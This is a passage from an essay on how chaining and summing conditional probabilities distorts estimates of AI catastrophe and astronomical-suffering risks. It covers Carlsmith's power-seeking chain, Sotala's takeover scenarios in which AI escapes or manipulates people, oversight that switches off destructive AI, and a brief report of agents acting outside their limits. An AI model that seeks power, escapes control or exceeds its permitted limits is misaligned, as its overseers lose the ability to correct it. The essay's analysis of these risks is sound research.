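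He wrote that he had used conditional probabilities and had said so in a footnote. His figure for the cryonics organization going out of business, for example, covered only cases in which society hadn't collapsed. He had also tried to take success at the earlier steps into account. He thought it fairly unlikely that running a simulation of him would cost too much, because a society that got that far would very probably have cheap and powerful computers. He could see only one realistic path to revival. He added that he wasn't a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work, had chosen a threshold before building the model, and would have signed up if the answer had fallen on the other side of it.

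Kaufman admits that it is very hard to imagine several surprising steps as already done, and he trusts such predictions less because of it. His first version also had so many "other" categories that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, which he corrected in a later version. He suggests catching such mistakes by looking for inconsistencies. For example, someone who gives 50% to a war, 50% to a war with Russia and 50% to a war with China has contradicted themselves, unless they expect to fight both countries or neither.

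He also thinks the method works in general. Businesses use it to estimate what share of people who enter a sales process will buy, and he reports that they do much better this way than by guessing the overall rate. But he gives no figures. Businesses can also measure how many visitors click, browse and pay, while nobody has that sort of data for any step on the way to an s-risk.

One commenter on the forum LessWrong jokes about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the multiplication rule is false. The rule is a theorem, so if the result is too low, either somebody gave a step the wrong conditional probability or the outcome didn't need every step. The same commenter points out that earlier steps can make later ones more or less likely. For example, we should become less confident that a team of AI developers will prevent the next problem if they noticed each earlier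 one only after it occurred, and a little more hopeful if they have prevented every problem so far.

Some forecasters multiply probabilities to correct the opposite error. In another forum discussion, one of them explains that people tend to overestimate the chance of geopolitical events, such as a war after a clash between two countries. The forecaster says that writing down everything that would still have to follow the clash usually lowers the estimate and makes it more accurate. This forecaster's longest chain had four steps.

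### Carlsmith's chain and the links between steps

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, applied the method to the danger that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones held:

- It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works (65%).
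- There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
- It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of these systems seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
- The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
- This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential (95%).

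The product is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%. When he tried low and high values for the steps, he got results from about 1% to about 40%.

Open Philanthropy, where he worked, asked other people to review the report, and they disagreed even more widely. One reviewer's six figures multiply to 3.5%. Another used only three steps, at 85%, 95% and 95%, and got more than 77%. This reviewer also thought the chain was backwards, because survival is what needs many things to go right.

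Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy, so as one precaution he rewrote the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. That isn't an independent check, since he deliberately kept his numbers consistent, and he doubts the exercise removed much bias. He also points out that a short argument can hide how many things the conclusion depends on. A critic of s-risks could fairly say the same about a scenario that sounds simple.

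One of his estimates shows how conditioning works. In the long version, he gives the step about difficulty 40%, assuming strong incentives to build the systems. In the short version, he drops that assumption and gives the step 35%. If incentives are strong in 80% of cases, he must be giving the step about 15% in the other cases, because 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%. He says the estimate is lower without strong incentives because fewer people would find a dangerous system attractive.

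*Multiple stages of fallacy (2023)*, a LessWrong post, uses Carlsmith's report to argue that people worry too much about missing routes and too little about links between steps. According to the post, people nearly always underestimate how strongly the steps are correlated. One reason is that a person's estimates for different steps rest on the same general beliefs. For example, someone may think AI disasters are unlikely because they trust society to resist powerful incentives. If they then assume for the sake of argument that society fails at one step, they should trust it less at every later step, but they may change their mind only about that one step and trust society as much as before.

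The other reason is that people often make these calculations because someone else finds the outcome likely. If the first three steps turn out as that person expected, their judgement deserves more trust on the fourth. The post compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to do the same with Boeing, even if the reasons for that bet are unrelated to the other three.

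An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose you consider two views of the world equally likely, and one gives each of five steps an 80% chance while the other gives each 20%. Each step by itself then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the five together gives about 3%. But each step that happens is evidence for the first view, which makes the next step more likely. The correct conditional probabilities are about 50%, 68%, 76%, 79% and 80%, and their product is about 16%.

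The post's evidence that people make this mistake is weak. Its author compared the probabilities that Carlsmith's reviewers gave for the different steps and found that most of the correlations were positive, so reviewers who gave one step a high probability tended to do the same for others. The author tells readers to give this almost no weight. There were only about a dozen reviewers, the correlations weren't independent of each other, and the author left out one reviewer and had to fill in figures for another. Even a much larger sample wouldn't prove the point, because a pessimistic reviewer can give every step a high probability and still have conditioned correctly on the earlier steps.

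### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, used a longer chain. They define transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they interpret as under $25 an hour, including any robot body. This is a much higher bar than a very clever but expensive machine. The table gives their estimates and the effect they expect the earlier steps to have.

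| Step by 2043 | Estimate, given the steps above | Effect of earlier success |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% | none (first step) |
| AGI learns faster than humans | 40% | not stated |
| AGI costs less than $25 an hour to run | 16% | more likely |
| Cheap, good robots exist in large numbers | 60% | more likely |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | more likely |
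| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | less likely |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | not stated |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | less likely |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | mixed |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | not stated |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they think they have avoided the usual mistakes. They chose steps general enough to cover many kinds of AI, and some of their conditional probabilities are higher than the unconditional ones while others are lower. A world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than ours does, but it would also be more dangerous. If the United States were about to build AGI, they argue, Russia might fear for its exports and its military power and lash out. Governments would also be more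 likely to regulate once large numbers of people feared for their jobs.

The paper also shows that a long chain of steps doesn't have to produce a tiny probability. Using the same framework, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders find transformative AGI rather likely by 2100.

The low estimate for 2043 comes mostly from the technical steps. If nothing could derail progress, the estimate would still be 1.1%. Running cost has the largest effect of any single step, and if it were certain to fall far enough, the estimate would be 2.5%. To reach 10%, the ten steps would have to average 79%, compared with 58% in the paper.

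One critic applied the paper's method to the paper itself. Suppose you have a 90% chance of not underestimating the first step, 80% for the second, and 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the next four, because each extra condition makes the judgement harder. Your chance of getting all six right is 8%. This is probably a joke, since it multiplies six invented probabilities to show that one shouldn't multiply six probabilities. But it is harder to imagine a world where nine conditions hold than a world where one does, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have no special way to avoid that problem.

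### What evidence from 2026 can test

Neither final estimate can be tested yet, as one runs until 2043 and the other until 2070, but there is already evidence on some of the steps. By October 2026 companies were competing to sell AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks, so the strong incentives Carlsmith describes plainly exist. His first step also looks more likely than it did in 2021, though it is still debatable whether any system has all the abilities he requires. If both steps were certain, his other four figures would multiply to about 10%.

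The later steps are harder to judge. Developers have reported agents that acted outside the limits set for them, which is relevant to how hard such systems are to control. But no AI system has done anything like $1 trillion of damage by seeking power, so the fourth step hasn't happened, and the last two can't happen without it.

The first two steps in the 2043 paper have probably become more likely as well, although no system can yet do nearly all valuable work. If both were certain, the paper's final estimate would rise from 0.4% to about 1.7%. Until somebody builds transformative AGI, nobody can say what it will cost per hour or how many chips the world will need to run it. Nothing has derailed AI so far, but only about a sixth of the period has passed. If the risk is spread evenly over the period, the probability of avoiding all five kinds of derailment has risen from 38% to 44%.

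Chains like these can also be used to check the forecaster. When an early step comes true, the figures for the later steps shouldn't change, because they were estimated assuming it would. A forecaster who feels the need to raise them without having learned anything else didn't condition properly, which was Silver's problem in March 2016.

### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

Philosophers of religion argued about long chains of steps well before the dispute over AI. In a book published in 2000, Alvin Plantinga objected to attempts to prove Christian doctrine from historical evidence, especially one by Richard Swinburne. In *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, Swinburne sets out the objection as a chain of claims: that God exists, that he would reveal something to humanity, that Jesus's teachings can sensibly be extended to the central Christian doctrines,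 that Jesus rose from the dead, that God endorsed his teachings by raising him, and that Jesus founded a church which teaches those doctrines and which God keeps from error. Plantinga gave these steps what he considered generous probabilities, around 0.8 or 0.9 each, and the product was 0.35.

Swinburne replies that the objection would count against any long argument in history or science, yet historians and scientists often reach very probable conclusions. Suppose someone randomly samples 90 widgets from a batch of 100 and finds that all 90 are red. The chance that the other ten are all red might reasonably be 90%. That chance is the product of ten conditional probabilities, one for each remaining widget, so they must average almost 99%. Conditional probabilities can be this high when the claims fit well with the evidence and with each other.

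His other reply is that Plantinga assumed all the evidence was available from the start. If each new claim comes with new evidence, the probability of the whole set can go up. Suppose A has a probability of 50%, and B has a probability of 30% given A, so the probability of both is 15%. Then evidence turns up that is twenty times as likely if both are true as it is otherwise. The probability of both rises to about 78%, which is higher than the 50% A alone had before the new evidence.

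Timothy McGrew had made much the same point against Plantinga. Plantinga (2006) continued the exchange in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities*, and McGrew and McGrew (2006) responded in *On the historical argument*. According to a question-and-answer column from Biola University, Plantinga accepted McGrew's analysis and insisted that he had only been objecting to Swinburne's original version of the argument. Thomas Crisp later tried to revive a similar principle about the resurrection. McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, answered that Crisp was trying to judge a concrete argument from the armchair, and that the same reasoning would be absurd in other contexts.

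These replies only partly help someone who thinks s-risks are likely. The widgets resemble each other, so the first 90 are strong evidence about the last ten. Space settlement and the capacity of machines to suffer are much less alike, so a very high probability of one given the other would need its own argument. Also, a forecast made today can use only today's evidence, so its probability can't rise from step to step in the way Swinburne describes.

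New evidence could still raise the probability of several steps at once. For example, if astronomers found enormous computers around another star, both space settlement and vast numbers of digital minds would seem more likely.

### A worked s-risk chain

The next table gives invented figures for one route, in which a civilization that has settled space exploits digital workers. The table combines survival and settlement into one step to keep the chain at five steps. The first column gives the probability of each step considered by itself, and the other columns give its probability assuming the earlier steps have happened.

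| Step | By itself | Given the earlier steps | Same, but settlers rarely permit suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| A civilization survives and settles space | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| It builds digital minds that can suffer | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| They exist in very large numbers | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Values or conflicts permit their suffering | 30% | 40% | 5% |
| The suffering persists | 30% | 60% | 60% |
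| Product | 0.24% | 2.6% | 0.3% |

Multiplying the first column gives 0.24%, but this makes the mistake that Yudkowsky attributes to Silver. The second column accounts for the links between the steps. Large numbers of digital minds may be unlikely overall, because in most futures nobody builds any or there is too little computing power to run many. But once a civilization has settled space and built such minds, large numbers are normal, so the figure rises from 30% to 90%. The suffering is also more likely to persist, since distance makes reform difficult and whoever permitted it may not want to end it. Multiplying the second column gives 2.6%, about eleven times as high.

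A critic can accept all of this and still argue for a lower number. Perhaps a civilization can't settle space without first learning to resolve its conflicts and restrain its most reckless members, because otherwise it would destroy itself. It would also have so many resources that it could easily spare its workers from suffering. If either argument is right, the civilizations that reach the fourth step are much kinder than average, and 5% may be a better figure than 40%. That gives 0.3%, which is nearly the same as the result of the careless calculation but now has an argument to support it.

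The selection could also work the other way. If several groups compete for space, the fastest to expand may be those that care least about anything besides expansion, including the welfare of their workers. If we assign the fourth step a probability of 80%, the probability of the whole chain is 5.2%. The estimate can therefore differ by a factor of sixteen depending on what we infer about the settlers from the fact that they settled space.

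Silver's mistake suggests a way to test these estimates. Suppose you learned that a civilization had settled space and was running vast numbers of digital minds that could suffer. The second column then implies a 24% chance that those minds will suffer on a huge scale and go on suffering, and the third column implies 3%. If the news would make you want to change those odds, you should change them in the chain now.

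## Adding up the separate routes

The chain at the end of the last section gave a probability for one route to an s-risk, through the exploitation of digital workers. Suppose a critic convinces everyone that this route has only a 0.3% chance, or far less. The critic still hasn't addressed the six other routes on the list.

In *Non-Negligible*, the Center for Reducing Suffering bases its main reply on this gap. It says that astronomical suffering could arise through "many independent pathways". Even if digital minds turned out to be impossible, for example, animal exploitation or authoritarian rule could still lead to an s-risk. To avoid an s-risk we "must win every way", and the chance that at least one pathway happens is higher than the chance of any single one, even if each is very improbable.

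Adding up the separate routes is a good answer to anyone who attacks one scenario and then dismisses the whole category. To justify dismissing the category, a critic needs an argument against every route or against something that all the routes depend on.

The chance that at least one route happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, so seven routes together are at most seven times as probable as the most probable of them. If the most probable route has a one-in-a-billion chance, the total is at most seven in a billion. For the total to exceed one in a million, the loosest cut-off the Center mentions, at least one of the seven needs a chance greater than one in seven million. That is a low bar, but clearing it still takes an argument, and the Center doesn't estimate the probability of any route. The case therefore rests mostly on its essay's other argument, that the mechanisms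 behind s-risks are familiar from history.

### Are the routes independent?

The Center's pathways have different causes, such as a dictator who tortures prisoners or a company that ignores the suffering of its software. But their probabilities aren't independent, because nearly all of them need a surviving technological civilization, a very large number of victims, and values or conflicts that let the suffering happen.

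Defenders themselves identify conditions that many routes share. The Center for Reducing Suffering identifies technology and population size as two variables that would make suffering worse in general. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks* says that astronomical suffering is arguably possible only with advanced technology, and that space colonization would multiply the number of sentient beings. Anything that permanently held back technology or expansion would therefore make many routes less likely at once.

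Discovering that digital minds are impossible would reduce the risk by more than the Center suggests. Two of the seven routes would fail outright, and three more would lose one of their two ways of getting enough victims. Suppose, for illustration, that a surviving civilization has a 50% chance of building digital minds that can suffer and, independently, a 40% chance of settling space. The chance that it does at least one is 70%, which drops to 40% if digital minds are impossible. The Center is right that the routes wouldn't all fail together, but this one discovery could still remove nearly half of the risk.

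The EA Forum gives a formula for such mixed cases, in which a disaster happens if conditions C₁ and C₂ both hold, or if C₃ holds. Most s-risks roughly require that a civilization survives, that it has digital minds or space settlement, and that its values or conflicts permit the suffering. Having two alternatives in the second condition helps the defender, but nearly every route still requires all three conditions.

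### The ceiling

Suppose three routes all depend on one condition, which has a 30% chance of being met. If it is met, the routes have chances of 5%, 3% and 2%, and are otherwise independent. All these figures are invented. The chance that none of the three happens is then 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 90.3%, so the chance of at least one is 9.7%. Multiplying that by 30% gives an overall chance of 2.9%.

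A defender might think of ten more routes at 5% each, or a hundred. The last column of the table shows the result if a forecaster forgets that the routes share a requirement and combines their overall chances, 1.5% for each 5% route, as if they were independent.

| Routes | At least one, if the requirement is met | Correct total | Total if the routes were fully independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first three | 9.7% | 2.9% | 3.0% |
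| Ten more at 5% | 45.9% | 13.8% | 16.6% |
| A hundred more at 5% | 99.5% | 29.8% | 78.6% |

The mistake hardly matters with three unlikely routes, but it is serious with a long list, because the correct total cannot exceed 30% however many routes the list includes.

So the shared requirement is usually the most useful thing to argue about. In the second row, halving the 30% also halves the total, from 13.8% to 6.9%, while completely refuting one of the 5% routes only lowers the total to 12.9%.

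Defenders who follow Yudkowsky's advice about conditional probabilities give a route a higher probability if its steps tend to happen together. They have to take these links into account again when adding up the routes, because for given individual chances, the probability that at least one route happens is lower if the routes tend to happen together.

### Counting routes twice and leaving routes out

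Given the requirement, the chances of the thirteen routes in the second row add up to 60%. Multiplying that by 30% gives 18%, but the correct figure is 13.8%. Addition gives too high a figure because it counts a future more than once if two or more routes happen in it.

The problem is worse when two entries on a list describe the same thing. A ruler who tortures simulated prisoners could appear under "cruel rulers" and again under "detailed simulations". In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, Sotala (2016) describes four ways for AI systems to gain a decisive advantage over humans and warns that they aren't mutually exclusive. An AI that had slowly acquired a lot of power might also find a way to quickly become much more capable.

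The safest method is to put the routes in order and estimate the chance of each, assuming none of the earlier ones happens. For the three routes above, this gives 5%, plus 3% of the remaining 95%, plus 2% of what remains after that, which comes to 9.7% again. If the second route is only the first under another name, it adds nothing, because its chance is zero once the first has been ruled out.

With this method, the later s-risk routes on the list should get lower figures than they would in isolation. If a civilization runs vast numbers of digital workers and none of them suffers, for example, that is some evidence that it treats its simulated animals well too.

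Any list is also likely to leave something out, and experiments suggest that people give too little weight to unlisted causes. The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that we can't foresee some routes because they depend on technologies that don't exist yet, just as nobody in earlier centuries could have pictured a city destroyed in seconds. This is a fair reason to add a line for unknown routes. But most of them would presumably also need a surviving civilization and a huge number of victims, so the same ceiling would apply to them.

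The exception is an unknown route that bypasses the requirement. If there is a 1% chance of such a route in the 70% of cases where the requirement isn't met, the total in the example rises from 13.8% to 14.5%, and 30% is no longer a strict limit. A defender can't set this chance as high as they like, though, because there may also be unknown safeguards, and nobody has a good way of estimating either.

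### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

One forum writer has pointed out that listing routes can lead to a *reverse* multiple-stage fallacy, the opposite of the mistake Yudkowsky described. Someone lists many ways an outcome could happen, slightly overestimates the probability of each, and ends up with a total probability that is much too high.

Twenty independent routes at 5% each give a 64% chance of at least one. If the right figure for each is 0.5%, the chance is only 9.5%. Both figures mean "very unlikely" to most people, and few have any feel for the difference for an event like an AI simulating the evolution of alien species. Reluctance to use extreme numbers raises the estimate for a long list of routes, just as it lowers the estimate for a long chain of steps.

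Errors multiply along a chain of steps, but they only add up across separate routes. If someone gives each of five steps half the probability it should have, the product is 32 times too low. If someone gives each of twenty routes double the probability it should have, the total is at most double what it should be. This helps defenders somewhat, but less than it seems, because errors about strange events can be much larger than a factor of two. If the true chance of each route is one in a million and someone gives each 1%, the total will be thousands of times too high.

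The forum writer adds that people rarely write such estimates down. They just say that the case for something is disjunctive, which hides the overestimate. This is a reasonable complaint about *Non-Negligible*, which says that nobody can calculate the precise probability of an s-risk and then concludes that treating it as low enough to neglect would be unreasonable. The conclusion may be correct, but readers have no figures to check for an overestimate.

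### Can things go wrong in more ways than they can go right?

Some defenders, such as David Althaus in an online discussion, argue more generally that good futures are conjunctive and bad ones disjunctive. For most people, Althaus said, a really good future would need to combine freedom from pain, boredom, injustice, loneliness and death, among other things. A terrible future, he argued, needs only one thing to go wrong, such as sadistic programmers, a failure of AI safety or a totalitarian takeover. He added that even an untalented writer can invent a convincing dystopia, while hardly anyone can describe a utopia in detail.

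Althaus said this holds "all else being equal" and that all else isn't equal. Even so, the argument proves less about s-risks than it appears to. Suppose a utopia needs six independent conditions, each with a 90% chance of being met. The chance of a utopia is then 53%, and the other 47% includes futures that are perfect except for some boredom as well as futures in which everyone has died. The argument gives us a reason to doubt that the future will be a utopia, but an s-risk requires much more than the absence of a utopia.

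Another participant in the discussion had a more useful picture. Most possible designs for a very powerful AI form a flat plain, where everyone dies without much suffering. A tall, narrow peak in the middle represents designs that do what people want, and the extremely deep pit around it represents designs that almost get it right. Most ways of failing are on the plain, but the chance of ending up in the pit depends on where developers are aiming and how accurate they are, and we can't learn either by counting designs.

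The same participant wondered whether people could rule out the worst futures all at once by working out what consciousness is and telling the AI what suffering means, though they admitted this would be very hard. If this approach could work, one success would close many routes. The bad outcome would then require both that nobody solves the problem and that nobody finds another way to prevent the suffering.

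DiGiovanni's version starts from the view, held by many people who care about the long-term future, that value is complex, so a world lacking a few of its ingredients is worth very little. Suffering seems simpler. DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who says that a world containing only intense, mindless pleasure might be good but surely not very good, whereas a world containing only intense pain is very bad and vastly worse than nothing. For people who agree with Hurka, most futures that fall short of the ideal would contain some suffering and little of what they value. Complex value may also take many times more resources to produce than simple pleasure.

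DiGiovanni accepts that the future could still be good on average if the rare ideal futures contain enough value. The argument is mainly about how to weigh good against bad. It makes a future worse than extinction more probable, because less bad would be needed to outweigh the good. It does little to raise the probability of an s-risk as historically defined, because that definition counts only suffering.

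DiGiovanni was responding to *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, in which Brauner and Grosse-Holz look at what the people or machines in charge will want. They expect future agents to have powerful tools for shaping the world to their preferences. Those preferences could be parallel to the ones we would have after careful reflection, orthogonal to them (the agents value things we are neutral about), or anti-parallel (the agents value exactly what we think is bad). Brauner and Grosse-Holz consider the first two likely and the third very unlikely. Even an AI whose only goal is paperclips has no particular dislike of flourishing lives, just as we have no particular dislike of paperclips.

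If they are right, we can learn very little from the number of possible bad worlds. There are far more ways to arrange bricks in a heap than in a house, but on a building site the bricks usually end up as a house because the builders want one.

However, part of their own case also rests on counting. They think anti-parallel preferences are unlikely partly because only a few of the vast number of possible preferences are exact opposites of ours. That argument would be strong if someone picked preferences at random, but it is weaker for agents whose values come from human history or from an attempt to copy human values, since human values already include revenge and cruelty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that most human preferences about other people are kind, though they admit this is hard to quantify.

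They also accept that preferences orthogonal to ours can have terrible side effects, as in factory farming. Several of the best-known s-risks are side effects of this kind, so the argument about what agents want mostly counts against the routes that require someone to intend the suffering.

How bad the side effects would be depends partly on what digital minds are like by default, which nobody knows. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that evolution may have made pain easier to produce than pleasure in animals. A single injury can stop an animal from ever reproducing again, whereas no single meal brings a comparable benefit, so pain had to be intense. Designers of digital minds wouldn't have to copy this asymmetry. If evolution is the main reason suffering seems so easy to produce, Hurka's comparison may not apply to machines.

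Their optimistic conclusion is compatible with a substantial s-risk. They say it depends on the good futures containing more value than the bad ones contain disvalue, and not necessarily on most futures being good. They think the good futures would contain more because people who want happiness would use many resources to create it, while hardly anyone would do the same for misery. Someone could accept all of that and still think there is, say, a 10% chance of severe suffering on an astronomical scale.

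### The same device in arguments about AI catastrophe

People who worry about AI also use disjunctive arguments, and have gone further in putting numbers on them. Sotala (2018) wrote *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* to answer a complaint much like the critique of s-risks. Most discussions of AI risk followed a single story, in which a research group builds an AGI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. Critics said this story had too many burdensome details, and Sotala agrees.

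He therefore looks for alternatives at each point in the story. The AI might not need to be superintelligent, because being very good at biological warfare, hacking or manipulating people could be enough. It might not need to escape either. Its owners could release it to make money or because they trusted it, or they could follow its advice so faithfully that it was in charge without anyone deciding it should be.

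These alternatives make a step more likely but don't remove it. The AI still needs both some dangerous ability and some way to act on it. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group very pessimistic about AI, makes the same kind of argument about one step in its case. It says the claim that an AGI able to do science could quickly outperform humans has a "disjunctive character", because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough.

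Sotala's summary table also shows how quickly scenarios multiply. It lists two levels of advantage for the AI, nine sources of its power, nine ways of becoming autonomous, and a choice between one AI and several. Together these give 324 combinations, before considering how capable the AI is when it stops cooperating. Sotala describes only four of them and doesn't treat the number as evidence. Doing so would be a mistake, because the combinations only divide the same few possibilities more finely.

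In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, a LessWrong discussion of his earlier posts, a sceptic objected that he had left out many things that must happen. This repeats the complaint about shared requirements. Another commenter pointed out that one could read a survey of proposed responses to dangerous AI as a disjunctive argument for *safety*, with each proposal as a separate way to succeed.

Nate Soares of MIRI, the EA Forum's example of someone with a disjunctive model, also starts from survival, but thinks it requires many things to go right together. The state of the world must allow somebody to use AI to make things good, researchers must solve the technical problem of giving AI the right goals, and the organizations that build AI must behave sensibly. Each of these conditions has several parts. He puts the chance of catastrophe in our lifetimes above 90%, and says people had misunderstood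 him as predicting a narrow, unlucky outcome.

Soares asks whether he is committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He answers that his conditions are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is, and he thinks humanity isn't very competent. He concludes that listing more problems can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. This sets a floor on the chance of survival by the same reasoning that produced the 30% ceiling.

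One reader replied that his list left out an important assumption, that an early AI which turned against humanity would win. If that were only 50% likely, humanity would often survive even with none of his conditions met.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn Soares's picture round. They ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years of AI without extinction, near-extinction or the loss of control over its own choices, and they find four main ways:

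- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (technical plateau).
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so (cultural plateau).
- Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying us (alignment).
- Some AI systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect them and switch them off (oversight).

Any one of these stories is enough to prevent disaster. The philosophers compare them to slices of Swiss cheese, a common picture in accident prevention, where disaster gets through only if the holes in all the slices line up. They estimate the chance that each story fails, assuming that the earlier ones have failed, and multiply these chances together. This is the ordering method described above, so they don't have to decide whether a future with both scientific barriers and a ban counts as one story or the other.

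They then work out what some imaginary people would conclude. Each figure in the first four rows is the chance that the story in that row comes true if the ones above it do not.

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
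| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues argue that the strong optimist is too confident, because each story faces a serious difficulty. A ban, for example, would need worldwide agreement, though every country has a reason to cheat. They consider a risk of at least 5% hard to avoid. If the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance, keeping the risk below 5% requires alignment and oversight together to have more than a 75% chance in the remaining cases.

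"AI Survival Stories" leaves open whether there are other ways to survive. Any other way would lower the risk. A fifth story with a 50% chance of coming true would cut the moderate optimist's figure from 6.25% to about 3%.

### How much depends on the framing

Carlsmith makes catastrophe depend on six conditions all holding. Soares makes survival depend on a list of conditions, so the failure of any one leads to catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues describe several routes to survival, so catastrophe requires all of them to fail. These forms are logically interchangeable, since "at least one of these happens" means the same as "not all of them fail". Anyone with consistent probabilities gets the same answer whichever form they use.

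People who are guessing can give very different answers solely because the questions are set out differently. Suppose someone who knows nothing about AI writes 50% beside every item, treating each figure as conditional on the items before it. Carlsmith's six conditions then give a 1.6% chance of catastrophe, and the four survival stories give 6.25%. If we treat Soares's three groups as three conditions for survival, they give 87.5%.

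A disagreement can also look larger or smaller depending on whether it is stated in terms of destruction or survival. The pessimist in the table thinks destruction is 6,561 times as likely as the strong optimist does, but their estimates of the chance of survival, 34% and 99.99%, differ by a factor of only about three. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply the 6,561 figure to survival.

Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that their approach shifts the burden of proof. Stories of destruction sound speculative, so people who doubt the risk can simply criticize them. When asked how humanity will survive, the doubters have to tell a story too, and it may be just as speculative. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) instead asks readers to imagine that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly and then look for scenarios that could have led there. This is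 a good way to find overlooked routes, but it can't tell us how probable they are, because readers assume the disaster from the start.

The critic's five steps from the start of this discussion look different if we treat them in the same way. To get the chain below one in a million, each step needs a probability of about 6%. This is equivalent to saying that each of five separate safeguards must work about 94% of the time, even in worlds where all the earlier ones have already failed. A critic who readily assigned 6% to each step may hesitate to claim that each safeguard is that reliable.

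The force of the Center's slogan that we must "win every way" also depends on whether the dangers are independent. If there were twenty independent dangers and a 97% chance of avoiding each, we would avoid them all only 54% of the time. But if the dangers share a requirement, we avoid them all whenever it isn't met. In the thirteen-route example, that happens 70% of the time. In another 16% of cases, the requirement is met but none of the routes happens.

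Those two figures make up the 86% chance of escape that goes with a 13.8% risk. They also imply that a civilization that meets the requirement has only a 54% chance of avoiding every route. A defender who accepts the 13.8% can't consistently think such a civilization would be safe nine times out of ten. If the chance of meeting the requirement is 30%, that belief gives a total risk of 3%.

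## What experiments show about judging chains and lists

Defenders accuse critics of listing too many steps, and are accused in turn of listing too many routes. For half a century, psychologists have studied how people judge both chains of steps and lists of routes. Their results depend heavily on whether people judge the whole event at once or estimate its parts and combine them.

### Betting on compound events

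In *On the subjective probability of compound events*, Bar-Hillel (1973) asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. People judged the series as if its probability were closer to that of its component events than it really was. They therefore overestimated the probability that all the events would happen (a conjunctive event) and underestimated the probability that at least one would (a disjunctive event).

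A bag of marbles shows why this is easy to do. Suppose 90% of the marbles are red, and you put each one back after drawing it. The chance of drawing seven reds in a row is 48%. If only 10% are red, the chance of drawing at least one red in seven tries is 52%. Both chances are close to a coin toss, but the 90% makes the first look like a good bet and the 10% makes the second look like a bad one.

Someone who finds a five-step s-risk scenario convincing because each step sounds likely may be overrating it as people overrated conjunctive bets, while someone who dismisses all s-risks because each route sounds unlikely may be underrating the chance that at least one happens. But this bias affects people's impression of the overall probability. A critic who multiplies five figures is calculating that probability instead, so Bar-Hillel's results don't contradict Yudkowsky, who was criticizing people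 who multiply.

### Why a detailed story can seem too likely

Adding detail to a story can never make it more probable, but people often judge as if it did. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) called this error the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*. In their best-known example, participants read about Linda, a 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. The great majority thought it more probable that Linda was a bank teller and an active feminist than that she was a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

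Professional forecasters made a similar error about world politics. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both that suspension *and* a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, using geometric means to limit the effect of a few high answers.

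The researchers found a smaller effect among 245 students. On average, those who considered a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people gave it a 2.2% probability, while those who considered a flood of that size caused by an earthquake in California gave it 3.1%.

Tversky and Kahneman think people naturally ask an easier question, how likely a diplomatic break would be if Russia invaded Poland, and let the answer influence them. A break would be quite likely in that case, and this raises their estimate of the chance that both events will happen, although the invasion itself is improbable.

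Adding a motive can have the same effect. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students about a businessman under police investigation and asked them to rank several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of the students ranked it as more likely than his being a drug addict. When it was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police, 50% did. In similar problems, adding a motive raised estimates if the motive was plausible but not one people would immediately have thought of.

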